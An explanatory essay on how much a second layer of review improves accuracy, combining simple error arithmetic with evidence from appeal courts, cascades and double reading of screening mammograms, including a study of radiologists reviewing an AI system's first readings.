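# How accurate is the review of reviewers? Evidence from courts, peer review, newsrooms and medicine

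## What reviewing a reviewer can add, in simple arithmetic

Meta-review is one person's review of another's judgment. An appeal court reviews a trial court's verdict. At a scientific conference, an area chair reads the referees' reports on a paper and decides whether to follow them. In some breast-screening programmes, a second radiologist reads each mammogram after the first, and some magazines employ fact-checkers to check what reporters have written. There may also be a third level of review. A senior radiologist may settle cases on which the first two disagree, and a supreme court may hear appeals from the appeal court.

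Institutions usually add a layer of review to make decisions more accurate, though it can serve other purposes. A supreme court, for instance, also settles what the law means. A second reviewer can catch the first reviewer's mistakes, but can also overturn decisions that were right. Accuracy improves only if the second reviewer corrects more mistakes than they introduce, which is harder than most people would guess. For example, a second reviewer who is exactly as accurate as the first, and whose word is final, doesn't improve accuracy.

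### What the second reviewer sees

The first-level decision is the judgment under review, such as a verdict, a diagnosis or a referee's report. Institutions differ mainly in what they show the person who checks it.

The simplest design repeats the judgment. For example, a second radiologist reads the same images without seeing the first opinion, which doctors call a blinded reading. A design that takes less work gives the reviewer the first opinion along with the material. The reviewer can then go straight to the doubtful step, but may be influenced by the first opinion. Courts mostly review a record under a rule of deference. In the US state courts that Halberstam examined in *Trial and Error* in 2015, the trial court establishes the facts and the appeal courts accept them, but the appeal courts judge afresh whether the trial judge applied the law correctly.

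Deference means leaving a decision standing because someone else made it. It can come from a legal rule, from habit, or from having read a colleague's confident opinion first. The three designs also expose different mistakes. If a jury believed a lying witness, the transcript may look sound, and an appeal court that takes the facts as given is unlikely to notice. A blinded second reader can catch a tumour that the first reader missed through inattention, but not one that the image does not show.

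### Who was right?

Two rates describe a reviewer's effect on first-level decisions. The correction rate is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer overturns, and the wrongful-overturn rate is the share of right decisions that the reviewer overturns. Both are difficult to measure, mainly because a researcher has to know which first-level decisions were wrong.

The best evidence is a reference standard, meaning later or better evidence about the truth, such as a biopsy after a mammogram or a DNA test after a conviction. Most medical conditions have no single error-free test, according to *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013). Researchers then often convene a panel of experts, who look at everything known about each patient and decide on a final diagnosis. The panel members are also reviewers, and they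 make errors of their own. Bertens and colleagues examined 81 diagnostic studies that relied on panels and found that 67 gave incomplete key information about the panel's methods. Only 29 explained how the panel handled disagreement among its members. Among studies that gave the panel's size, the most common size was two.

When few first-level decisions are wrong, even a small error rate in the reference standard can make a reviewer look much less accurate, because many of the decisions the standard counts as wrong were right. Suppose 10% of first-level decisions are wrong, the reviewer is flawless, and the standard misclassifies 5% of cases at random. Of every 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, the standard will mark 140 as wrong, but 45 of those were right. Of those 140, the reviewer overturns only the 95 that were wrong, so its correction rate appears to be 68%.

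When researchers have no standard to judge reviewers against, they commonly report how often two reviewers agree. Kundel and Polansky, in *Measurement of observer agreement*, a 2003 review for radiologists, treat agreement as a measure of reliability, which can stand in for accuracy only occasionally and "with great care". Suppose two reviewers are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and err independently. They will agree on 68% of cases, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. If they instead make exactly the same mistakes, perhaps because they had the same teacher, they will agree on 100% of cases, but each will still be right on 80%, and the second reviewer will be useless as a check on the first. Agreement is good evidence of truth when reviewers err independently (the first pair's shared answers are right 94% of the time), but the agreement rate alone cannot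 establish that they do.

The last common measure is the reversal rate, the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer overturns, rightly or wrongly. It is popular because courts and agencies can count reversals without knowing the right answer in any case.

### The net gain of a layer

Let e be the error rate of the first-level decisions, c the correction rate and s the wrongful-overturn rate. Out of all decisions, a share e is wrong, and the reviewer repairs a fraction c of those. A share 1 − e is right, and the reviewer spoils a fraction s of those. The change in accuracy is therefore

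gain = e·c − (1 − e)·s

(This takes decisions with two possible answers, so that overturning a wrong one makes it right. With more than two answers, a reviewer can replace one mistake with another, and the gain is smaller.)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and a reviewer overturns half of the wrong ones and 3% of the right ones. The reviewer corrects 50 errors and introduces 27. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92.3%, and the reversal rate is 7.7%. More than a third of the reversals are mistakes, even though the reviewer rarely overturns a correct decision, because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones nine to one.

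A layer raises accuracy when the gain is above zero, which requires c/s to exceed (1 − e)/e. This threshold, the break-even ratio, rises steeply as the first level improves.

| First-level error rate | Break-even ratio | Highest wrongful-overturn rate that a 50% correction rate can offset |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 20% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.5% |

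So the more accurate the first-level decisions are, the better their reviewer has to be at telling right decisions from wrong ones. It also matters which cases reach the reviewer. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell 1995) bases the case for appeals on what litigants know about the mistakes in their own trials. If the losers with good grounds are the ones who appeal, e is higher among appealed cases than among all cases, so the break-even ratio is lower.

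A second reviewer who is only as good as the first doesn't improve accuracy if the second answer simply replaces the first. Suppose the second reviewer judges the case from scratch, independently, with the same error rate e on every kind of case. Then c is 1 − e and s is e, so c/s equals the break-even ratio. With an error rate of 20%, the replacement corrects 16 decisions in every hundred and spoils 16. To improve accuracy, a final reviewer must be better than the first, see better evidence, or overturn only when fairly sure, or the institution must combine the two opinions instead of letting the later one win.

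### Deference and noise

A layer can fail to raise accuracy in two quite different ways, and they call for opposite remedies.

Deference reduces the gain from review. Suppose the reviewer in the worked example copies the first decision in a fraction d of cases, chosen without regard to their merits, and reviews the rest as before. The correction rate c, the wrongful-overturn rate s and the gain are then all multiplied by 1 − d. With d at 80%, the correction rate falls to 10%, the wrongful-overturn rate to 0.6%, and the gain from 2.3 percentage points to less than half a point. If the reviewer defers in nearly every case, c and s are both near zero, and the review adds cost with almost no effect on accuracy.

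The other is noise, which means that whether a decision is overturned depends too little on whether it was wrong. A layer is noisy when c/s is below break-even. In the extreme case, a reviewer overturns 7.7% of decisions by lottery. The reversal rate is the same as the useful reviewer's, but c and s are both 7.7%, so with a first-level error rate of 10%, accuracy drops by about 6.2 points, to under 84%. More copying would shrink c and s by the same factor. This would reduce the harm but could never make the reviewer useful, because c/s would not change.

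Selective restraint differs from copying. If the useful reviewer adopts a stricter threshold and leaves doubtful decisions alone, c might fall from 50% to 30% and s from 3% to 0.5%. Reversals would then drop by more than half, to about 3.5%, and the gain would rise slightly, from 2.3 points to 2.6. On these figures, a rule that courts should overturn only clear errors makes sense, provided that judges apply it by sorting clear errors from doubtful ones and not by reading less, which would be copying.

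Halberstam's study of state supreme courts is the most careful attempt among these works to infer accuracy from reversal rates without a reference standard. He separates reversals of right decisions from reversals of wrong ones, much as above, and makes two assumptions: the high court is right more often than not, and it is equally likely to be right whether the case calls for affirming or reversing. Since the courts in his data reverse fewer than half of the decisions they review, these assumptions imply that most of those decisions should have been affirmed, and that a higher reversal rate means a less accurate high court. In more than 20,000 decisions from 1995 to 1998, five-judge courts reversed 28% of the time. The rate was 3 to 4 percentage points higher for seven-judge courts, and another 9 to 10 points higher for nine-judge courts. Within courts that sometimes sat in smaller panels,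 the rate was about 2 points higher for each extra judge. Halberstam takes this as a sign that larger panels make worse decisions. He checked whether larger courts had more resources, chose their cases differently or were of higher quality, and none of these explained the pattern away.

The pattern may well be real, but the inference depends heavily on assuming equal accuracy in both kinds of case, which forces c and s to add up to one. Without that assumption, the conclusion doesn't follow. If the correction rate in the worked example rises from 50% to 80%, the reversal rate rises from 7.7% to 10.7%, and final accuracy is 95.3%. If the correction rate stays at 50% and the wrongful-overturn rate rises from 3% to 6.3%, the reversal rate is again 10.7%, but final accuracy is 89.3%, which is worse than with no review. Counting reversals therefore can't distinguish the two courts.

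### Several reviewers and the errors they share

Although one equally good reviewer adds nothing by overruling the first, three can add a good deal by voting. If each is independently right 80% of the time, all three are right on 51.2% of cases and exactly two on another 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. An institution can get the same accuracy by using a third reviewer only for arbitration, to settle the 32% of cases on which the first two disagree. Voting helps here because it takes two dissenters to overturn the first reviewer. Both dissent from 64% of the first reviewer's wrong decisions but only 4% of the right ones. The ratio is 16, and overturning decisions improves accuracy when it exceeds 4.

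The general result is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states in modern form. If each member of a group has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and whether one is right is independent of whether the others are, then the probability that a majority is right rises with the (odd) size of the group and approaches certainty. The votes are like tosses of a coin slightly biased towards the right answer, and the more tosses there are, the more likely it is that most of them land on that side.

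When reviewers are not equally competent, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best reviewer alone. If one reviewer is right 90% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time, the majority is right in only 79.2% of cases.

A worse problem is that reviewers' errors may not be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why people's judgments can be correlated even if they never confer and vote in secret. Reviewers work from the same evidence, learned the same concepts and methods, and may sit in the same hot room. When one reviewer is wrong, it is more likely that something about the case is misleading, so the next reviewer is more likely to be wrong too. Adding reviewers does not remove these shared errors, which are mistakes that several reviewers make on the same case.

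Suppose 10% of cases mislead every reviewer, because the witness lied convincingly or the slide came from the wrong patient. If each reviewer is still right in 80% of all cases, each must be right in 88.9% of the other cases.

| Number of reviewers voting | Majority right, errors independent | Majority right, 10% of cases misleading everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
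| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Without limit | 100% | 90% |

Testing the reviewers one at a time would show no difference between the two columns. In the right-hand column, going from three reviewers to five adds about two points, and all further reviewers together add one more. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a theorem of this kind. If judgments are independent once the common causes are fixed, and reviewers lean towards the truth more often than away from it, larger groups are more accurate, but their accuracy approaches a ceiling. That ceiling is the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral. Getting past it takes different evidence, such as a new test or a new witness.

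### When reviewers see each other's verdicts

Copying harms a vote more than it harms a single reviewer. If the second and third members of the 80% panel each copy the first with probability one half, the gain from voting falls to a quarter, from 9.6 points to 2.4. Overturning the first member requires both of the others to dissent independently, and each is now half as likely to do so.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that perfectly rational people will do such copying, not just lazy or timid ones. An informational cascade begins when a person's best choice is to follow the earlier decisions they have seen, whatever their own information suggests. One example in the paper is a manuscript submitted to one journal after another. A referee who learns that another journal rejected it has some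 reason to lean towards rejection, and a referee who hears of two rejections has more.

In their simplest model, reviewers decide in turn between two options that are equally likely to be right at the start. Each has a private impression that is right 80% of the time, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the impressions behind them. The first reviewer follows their own impression. The second agrees with the first if their own impression does, and otherwise tosses a coin because the evidence is evenly balanced. When the first two verdicts match, the third reviewer should agree with them even against a contrary impression, since that impression cancels out only the first verdict and the second is still some evidence. The third verdict then carries no new information, so the fourth reviewer faces the same choice as the third, and so does every later reviewer.

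Suppose reviewers are each 80% accurate and give their verdicts in turn, seeing the earlier ones. The first two verdicts settle the outcome on the right answer 72% of the time and on the wrong one 12% of the time. In the other 16%, they cancel out and the process starts again. With an unlimited number of reviewers, the probability of settling on the right answer is p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)], where p is each reviewer's accuracy, or 85.7% in this case. A majority vote of three reviewers who don't see each other's verdicts is more accurate.

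Thirty years later, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey by the same three economists with Omer Tamuz, reported that people who see only each other's actions realise less than half of the improvement that pooling all their private information would bring, however good that information is. The order of decisions also matters. If the first person to decide is known to be even slightly better informed than the others, everyone after can rationally follow immediately, leaving the group only as accurate as that one person. As a precaution against this, the survey notes, judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, according to the Talmud. Some courts, including those of the US Navy, still do something similar.

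Real reviewers usually give reasons with their verdicts, as judges do in opinions and referees do in reports. A later reader who can weigh those reasons is closer to the case where private information is visible, and in that case the model has no such trap. The cascade model fits best where reviewers pass on little more than a ticked box, a score, or a note that two colleagues have already signed.

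### Approval by all, approval by any

A vote treats both kinds of mistake alike, but many institutions instead require every reviewer's approval or accept the approval of any one. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) compares these two rules. In the paper's hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a lower bureau and then a higher one approve it. In its polyarchy, a project that one firm turns down can try another, so one approval is enough. If each reviewer approves a given project with probability p, the hierarchy approves it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The polyarchy therefore approves more projects, both good and bad.

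Suppose two reviewers each have an 80% chance of approving a good project and a 20% chance of approving a bad one, they judge independently, and half the projects are good. Of 100 projects, one reviewer alone wrongly rejects 10 and wrongly approves 10. If both must approve, there are 18 wrongful rejections and 2 wrongful approvals. If either approval is enough, there are 2 wrongful rejections and 18 wrongful approvals. All three arrangements are right 80% of the time, so the second reviewer changes the mix of mistakes but not the total. Radiologists describe the same trade-off in terms of sensitivity, the share of true cases a reader catches, and specificity, the share of non-cases a reader correctly clears. If patients are recalled when either of two such readers sees something suspicious, sensitivity rises from 80% to 96% and specificity falls from 80% to 64%.

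In Sah and Stiglitz's account, the better rule depends on the projects that one reviewer would approve and the other reject. If those projects are worth having on average, approval by either reviewer should be enough; if not, both should have to approve. This depends partly on how common good projects are. With the same reviewers but only one good project in ten, requiring both approvals gives the right decision 92.8% of the time, and accepting either gives it only 67.2% of the time. It also depends on how much harm each mistake does. If wrongly approving a bad project does five times the damage of wrongly rejecting a good one, then in the half-and-half example requiring both approvals does much less damage than accepting either, although it is no more accurate.

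The break-even ratio also changes when one kind of error does more harm than the other. The new ratio is the old one multiplied by the harm of overturning a right decision and divided by the harm of leaving a wrong one in place. At a first-level error rate of 10%, the ratio falls from 9 to 1.8 if leaving a wrong decision in place is five times as harmful as overturning a right one, and rises to 45 if the reverse is true. A layer of review that lowers accuracy may therefore be worth keeping, and one that raises it may not be, even before counting the expense of the extra evaluations, which *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) weighs against the gains.

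The arithmetic so far has taken e as given, but the prospect of review may change how people decide at the first level. In Sah and Stiglitz's 1985 model, reviewers in a hierarchy rationally set a lower bar than those in a polyarchy, partly because the lower bureau knows that someone will recheck its approvals. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) argues that the threat of appeal improves decisions even when nobody appeals, because judges who expect an appeal against a bad decision take care not to make one. *Does the Appeals Process Reduce the Occurrence of Legal Errors?* (Chopard, Fain and Roussey, 2018) finds conditions under which an appeals process can instead lead the trial judge to put in less effort. One of them is that the judge cares more about legal errors than about reputation.

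These results are theoretical and do not settle which effect is larger in any actual court or clinic. In the worked example, the reviewer repairs half of the wrong decisions and spoils 3% of the right ones. If first-level decision-makers became less careful because of the review, a rise in their error rate from 10% to about 15% would cancel the whole gain.

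## Second readers of screening mammograms

Breast-screening programmes invite women without symptoms to have a mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts) every two or three years. A reader, usually a radiologist, decides from the images whether to recall the woman for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. In double reading, a second reader also decides from the same images whether to recall her. Double reading is standard in much of Europe, but most American screening relies on one reader.

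Programmes differ in what the second reader sees and in what happens after a disagreement. In the Dutch studies below, a woman was called back if either reader recommended it. English and Scottish centres send disagreements to a third reader or a small group for arbitration.

Second readings of screening mammograms come with better evidence about who was right than most kinds of meta-review. Further imaging or a biopsy usually settles whether a recalled woman has cancer. If a woman with cancer is not recalled, the tumour is often found later, either between screening appointments (an interval cancer) or at the next screen. Researchers can link these findings to the earlier readings and count missed cancers and needless recalls separately.

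A weakness of this reference standard is that a tumour found two years after a mammogram may have been invisible on it. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) cites reviews in which radiologists who knew of the later diagnosis could see only 20–25% of interval cancers on the earlier images. In the other cases, the decision to pass the mammogram also turned out to be wrong, but no second reader could have corrected it from the same images.

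### What the second reading adds

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 consecutive screening examinations in the south of the Netherlands. The thirteen radiologists each read at least 10,000 mammograms a year, and the second reader never saw the first reader's decision. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not. The second reading therefore raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 examinations and false positives (recalls of women without cancer) from 23.4 to 28.7.

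If all errors count the same, the second reading made the programme less accurate, since it corrected 82 mistakes and introduced 530. This happened because so few of the women whom the first reader passed had cancer (about 250 of 96,085, counting interval cancers), not because the second readers were bad at their job. They caught a third of those cancers and recalled only 0.55% of the healthy women, so their correction rate was about 59 times their wrongful-overturn rate. With so few cancers to find, that ratio had to be about 383 for corrections to equal new errors. The Dutch rule also prevented second readers from offsetting their errors by cancelling the first reader's needless recalls, because a recall by either reader was enough.

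On these numbers, the second reading is worthwhile if missing a cancer does more than about 6.5 times as much harm as a needless recall. Of the 530 women recalled needlessly, 422 had only further imaging and 108 had a biopsy. Those harms are real, but most people would probably accept six or seven such recalls to find one dangerous cancer early.

Some of the extra cancers, however, may not have been dangerous. Twenty-one of the 82 were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Of the 61 invasive cancers, 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first readers found. Some small, slow-growing tumours would never cause a woman trouble in her lifetime, and finding one leads to treatment she didn't need. A biopsy cannot identify these cases of overdiagnosis, so they count as successes under the reference standard. Coolen and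 colleagues also point out that the first readers knew someone would read after them. They might have read differently if they had been the only readers, in which case the comparison with single reading does not accurately measure what the second reader adds.

Other countries' figures are similar. In the Dutch series, the second reader alone found 11.7% of the cancers that the radiologists detected. The figure was 8.9% (627 of 7,055) in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), which covered 805,206 women in England. The extra cancers there also tended to be smaller and of lower grade. In Norway, Martiniussen and colleagues found that 23% of the cancers detected at screening had been marked by only one of the two readers. If the two readers contributed equally, each alone marked about 11 or 12% of the cancers.

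Both readers miss the same cancer more often than they would if their errors were independent. The Norwegian readers had both passed 81% of the women who later had interval cancers. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers in the English NHS* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) reports both readers' decisions for 401,682 women in England whose second reader was blinded, and the cancers found up to and including the next screen. Second readers passed 46% of all the women with cancer, but 87% of those the first reader had passed. Many of these shared errors were probably unavoidable, because more than a third of the cancers were found only at the next screen, about three years later.

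The English figures can also be used to work out what would happen if the second reader's decision replaced the first, so that the second reader could cancel a recall as well as add one.

| First reader's decision | Women | Second reader decided the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, cancer | 3,343 | 418 (12.5%) |
| Recalled, no cancer | 17,050 | 7,634 (44.8%) |
| Recalled, cancer | 3,513 | 262 (7.5%) |
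| Passed, no cancer | 377,776 | 5,948 (1.6%) |

The second reader would correct 39.5% of the wrong decisions (the first two rows) and wrongly overturn 1.6% of the right ones (the last two). The correction rate is 24 times the wrongful-overturn rate, a little above the break-even ratio of 19, so accuracy would rise from 94.9% to 95.4%. More than nine-tenths of this gain comes from fewer needless recalls. Replacing the first reader's decision with the second's improves accuracy only because the second readers were slightly better than the first, perhaps because senior staff more often read second.

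### Reading with the first opinion in view

For all of these figures, the second reader was meant to work without knowing the first reader's decision. English centres don't always blind the second reader in this way. Their software can hide the first reader's opinion behind the word "Entered", but centres choose whether to use the option. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blinded and unblinded second reading among 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. The data came from the CO-OPS trial, which tested whether the order in which readers view mammograms affects their performance. About a third of the women had a blinded second reader.

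When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screen, second readers agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. It was as if about one in six of the readers who would have disagreed went along with the recall instead. When the first reader had passed the woman, second readers recalled 2.3% whether or not they could see the decision. This is probably because readers pass about 95% of women, so a colleague's pass is expected, while a recall suggests that there is something to find.

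In England, a copied recall matters because it prevents arbitration. If the two readers disagree, someone else looks at the case, but if both recall the woman, she usually goes straight to further tests. Cooper and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this. After arbitration, the positive predictive value of a recall (the share of recalled women who had cancer) was 22.1% where the second reader was blinded and 20.6% where the reader was not. Sensitivity, estimated with interval cancers from the next three years, was almost identical, at 82.4% and 82.6% respectively. Blinding was therefore associated with slightly fewer needless recalls and no measurable drop in the cancers detected.

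It is less clear that blinding caused the improvement, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge. Most centres either always or never blinded the second reader, and the two groups may have differed in their staff or the women they served. First readers have no earlier opinion to copy, yet they also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%), a gap more than half the size of the one among second readers. First readers may behave differently when they know a colleague will see their decision, but the gap could equally reflect differences between centres. However, the association also appeared within the six centres that used both practices.

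The evidence that second readers follow the first reader's recalls is stronger than the evidence that blinding improves screening. Second readers at unblinded centres recalled more of the women whom the first reader had recalled, but no more of those whom the first reader had passed, so a general readiness to recall does not explain the difference.

An earlier comparison in the south of the Netherlands had a better design. For two years the programme alternated month by month between blinded and unblinded second readings, so differences between centres can't explain the result. Sensitivity was 83% in the blinded months and 76% in the others, according to Cooper and colleagues' summary, and interval cancers fell from 2.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 screens. But false positives rose from 2.2% to 2.6% of women, or about four more needless recalls for each extra cancer found at screening.

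Dutch second readers seem to have followed the first reader's passes, whereas English ones followed only recalls. The Dutch programme had no arbitration and recalled every woman about whom the readers disagreed, so copying a recall would have changed nothing. Unless the first readers also changed their habits from month to month, the extra cancers must have come from women whom the first reader had passed. The difference between the countries may arise because a Dutch reader who contradicted a pass sent the woman for tests on that opinion alone, which might make an unsure reader hold back, while an English reader who did so only sent her images to arbitration.

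*Biasing Influence of 'Mental Shortcuts' on Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Branch, Santana and Hegdé, 2022) tested how strongly an earlier opinion can sway radiologists, using opinions that contained no information. Before viewing a mammogram, radiologists saw a percentage that they believed was a colleague's estimate of the chance of cancer, but a computer had picked it at random. They entered their own estimate, looked at the image and then estimated again. The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that a mammogram with cancer would get a higher final estimate than one without, so guessing would score 0.5. In the second of two experiments, 15 radiologists scored 0.71 on mammograms for which they saw no number and 0.48, no better than chance, on those for which they saw one.

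This is much more influence than any screening programme has reported, and the study's design probably contributed to it. Participants had to commit to a number before seeing the image, and some images appeared for only a fifth of a second. Each person judged just 12 cases, too few to discover that the supposed colleague was useless. Some participants were trainees or specialists in other fields. Branch and colleagues present the result as proof that an earlier opinion can override an image, and they expect the effect to be weaker under most conditions.

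### Senior and junior readers

Copying a better reader may do little harm, so it matters who reads first. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 cases from north-east Scotland, read by 11 people with 1 to 20 years of experience. The second reader began blinded to the first reader's opinion and identity but could choose to see them.

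The researchers measured agreement within each of 81 pairs of readers and found that it was higher when the first reader was experienced and lower when the second reader was. The strongest correlation (−0.40) was between agreement and how much more experience the second reader had than the first. This suggests that junior second readers deferred to senior colleagues, because if experienced readers were merely easier to agree with, their experience should have raised agreement in both positions. The records do not show which second readers had looked at the first opinion.

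De Vries and colleagues found that pairs of readers who agreed more did not detect fewer cancers and had similar recall rates. These pairs also sent fewer cases to arbitration. A pair with agreement of 0.8 on the researchers' scale, where 1 is perfect, sent about 36 fewer per 1,000 than a pair at 0.4.

The study is weak evidence that deference is harmless. Some pairs had read only about a hundred cases together. With fewer than nine cancers per 1,000 women, such a pair would find about one on average. Detection rates for individual pairs ranged from zero to 31 per 1,000, so the noise could easily hide a moderate effect. The study also had no data on interval cancers, which are the best sign that both readers missed a cancer.

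De Vries and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two readers would reach by chance. Quinn and colleagues found that kappa is misleading when recalls are rare. English readers agreed on 93.6% of first screens and 97.2% of later ones, where they had old images for comparison, but kappa was about 0.62 for both. The Scottish pairs recalled between 1.4% and 7.9% of women, so differences in recall rate could explain some of the differences in kappa. This is less of a worry because the researchers found no significant correlation between a pair's kappa and its recall rate.

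De Vries and colleagues suggest that newly qualified readers could start as unblinded second readers, because they would learn from seeing the first reader's opinion. That may be good training, but it means that the person most likely to defer is checking a senior colleague. For an independent check, it would be better if neither reader saw the other's opinion, or if the junior read first, just as junior judges voted before senior ones in the Sanhedrin.

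### The Strasbourg experiment

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Strasbourg University Hospital on whether second readers kept or changed right and wrong first opinions when they could see them and made the final decision. The researchers used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either one of five radiologists or a commercial AI system read each case first and drew boxes around anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then each read all 220 cases and could accept, dismiss or add to the boxes. For each second reader, the researchers randomly assigned half the cases to an AI first reading and half to a human one. In a separate random half, they told the second reader whether the first reading came from AI or a radiologist. Biopsies and two years of normal follow-up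 were the reference standard.

The researchers scored each breast separately, which gives 1,760 double readings (220 women, two breasts, four second readers).

| First reading | Number | Overturned by the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| False alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| Cancer correctly marked | 316 | 13 (4%) |
| Healthy breast correctly passed | 998 | 55 (6%) |

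The first readings were wrong in 446 cases, and the second readers corrected 213 of them, a correction rate of 47.8%. They wrongly overturned 68 of the 1,314 correct ones, a wrongful-overturn rate of 5.2%. With an error rate of 25.3%, the net-gain formula gives 0.253 × 0.478 − 0.747 × 0.052, or about 8.2 percentage points, a rise in accuracy from 74.7% to 82.9%. The second readers overturned 16% of the first readings, and about a quarter of those reversals were mistakes.

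Nearly all of the improvement came from dismissing false alarms. Among the breasts with cancer, the second readers found 20 that the first had missed and dismissed 13 that the first had marked, for a net gain of seven.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the sample. Nearly 4 in 10 of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 in ordinary screening, and the radiologists did not have earlier mammograms for comparison, which usually help them avoid false alarms. So many first readings were wrong that the break-even ratio was only about 3, well below the second readers' ratio of 9. The break-even ratio in the English figures above was 19, so a second reader with Strasbourg's two rates would make those decisions less accurate, although the rates would surely change with easier cases and earlier mammograms for comparison.

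The published numbers are also inconsistent. Tested separately, the AI system was right on 74.0% of breasts and the five radiologists on 84.5% on average. An even mixture of the two should have been right about 79% of the time, but the published figure is 74.7%. If 79% is closer to the truth, the second readers added closer to 4 percentage points than 8.

The separate figures also suggest that the second reading improved accuracy much more when the AI system read first. In those cases accuracy rose from 74.0% to 80.8%, compared with a rise from 84.5% to 85.0% when a radiologist read first. After a radiologist's first reading, the second reader raised sensitivity from 84.3% to 90.7% but lowered specificity from 84.5% to 83.6%. Healthy breasts were common enough in the sample for the drop in specificity to cancel most of the benefit.

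Second readers corrected the AI system's errors more readily than their colleagues' errors. Sossavi and colleagues compared first readings that were equally right or wrong, and found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reading came from the AI system. They attribute this mainly to second readers dismissing the system's false alarms, and suggest that the radiologists were more sceptical of the system because they knew it had lower specificity.

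Scepticism is probably only part of the explanation, because some of the AI system's mistakes were easy to spot. Second readers dismissed 63% of its false alarms over large, benign calcium deposits, but only 21% of those over benign masses, which look more like cancer. Radiologists also share training and habits, so a colleague's mistake is more likely to look reasonable to them than a machine's. The scepticism also led second readers to dismiss 13 correctly marked cancers. The AI system, not a radiologist, had marked all of them.

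Although second readers corrected the AI system more readily, final accuracy was still lower when it read first, because it raised many more false alarms and the second readers removed only some of them. The study tested one product at one setting, which the researchers chose to match the radiologists' sensitivity. The product's maker, Hera-MI, is among the authors' affiliations. In Britain, the EDITH trial of an AI-assisted screening tool is about to start recruiting patients, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*.

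Telling second readers who had read first improved their decisions. They made corrections in 19.1% of cases when they knew the first reader was the AI system, compared with 13.6% when they did not. (These percentages appear to be shares of all the AI system's readings, right or wrong, so they are not comparable with the 47.8% above.) Across AI and human first readings together, disclosure raised the odds of a correct final decision by about 40%. The second readers had all seen a summary of the system's accuracy and common mistakes beforehand, so knowing that a reading came from the AI gave them some idea of which boxes to doubt. Of the 13 dismissed cancers, seven were dismissed with disclosure and six without, so there is no sign that the extra corrections led to more missed tumours, though 13 cases are too few to rule this out.

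## Arbitration when two mammogram readers disagree

When two readers disagree about a mammogram, arbitration spares many healthy women needless tests. But arbitrators may also overrule a reader who correctly suspected cancer, and send the woman home without further tests.

### Which cases reach an arbitrator

If both readers pass a woman, nobody looks at her images again, and if only one recalls her, the case goes to arbitration. Centres differ in how they handle women whom both readers recall. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes five English services. Three arbitrated only disagreements, and two arbitrated every recall. At the first three, about seven in ten recalled women went straight to further tests, so no arbitrator could cancel a false alarm that both readers had raised.

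The arbitrator may be a third reader or a small panel. In Norway the two original readers discuss the case and consult a third only if they still disagree. Arbitrators usually look at the current mammogram, the images from the previous screening round and whatever the two readers wrote, so their review is not blinded. They have no new test results.

No form of arbitration can detect the cancers that neither reader flagged, which are most of the cancers that screening misses. An arbitrator can only confirm or wrongly dismiss a cancer that at least one reader flagged.

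### Disagreements between human readers

Most disagreements are false alarms. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, reviewed 815 disagreements at a screening unit in Northern Ireland. Consensus meetings recalled 312 of the women, and 40 of those recalled had cancer. To judge the meetings, we also need to know what happened to women who were not recalled. Norway's cancer registry has that information for a much larger group.

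Martiniussen and colleagues counted about 35,800 disagreements between mammogram readers in Norway. Consensus discussions led to the recall of 8,810 of these women, and 697 cancers were found. The other 27,008 women were dismissed, and 340 of them were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Consensus therefore cleared about 77% of the women without cancer, but also a third of those with it. Some of the 340 cases were probably unavoidable. About 0.55% of women whom both readers had passed had a cancer by the next screen, and at that rate about 150 of the dismissed women would have had one even if the mark that worried one reader meant nothing. The rest look like cancers that one reader correctly flagged and the discussion wrongly dismissed. Among interval cancers in the dismissed women, 42% had spread to the lymph nodes, about the same as in women whom both readers had passed, so these cancers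 were not especially harmless.

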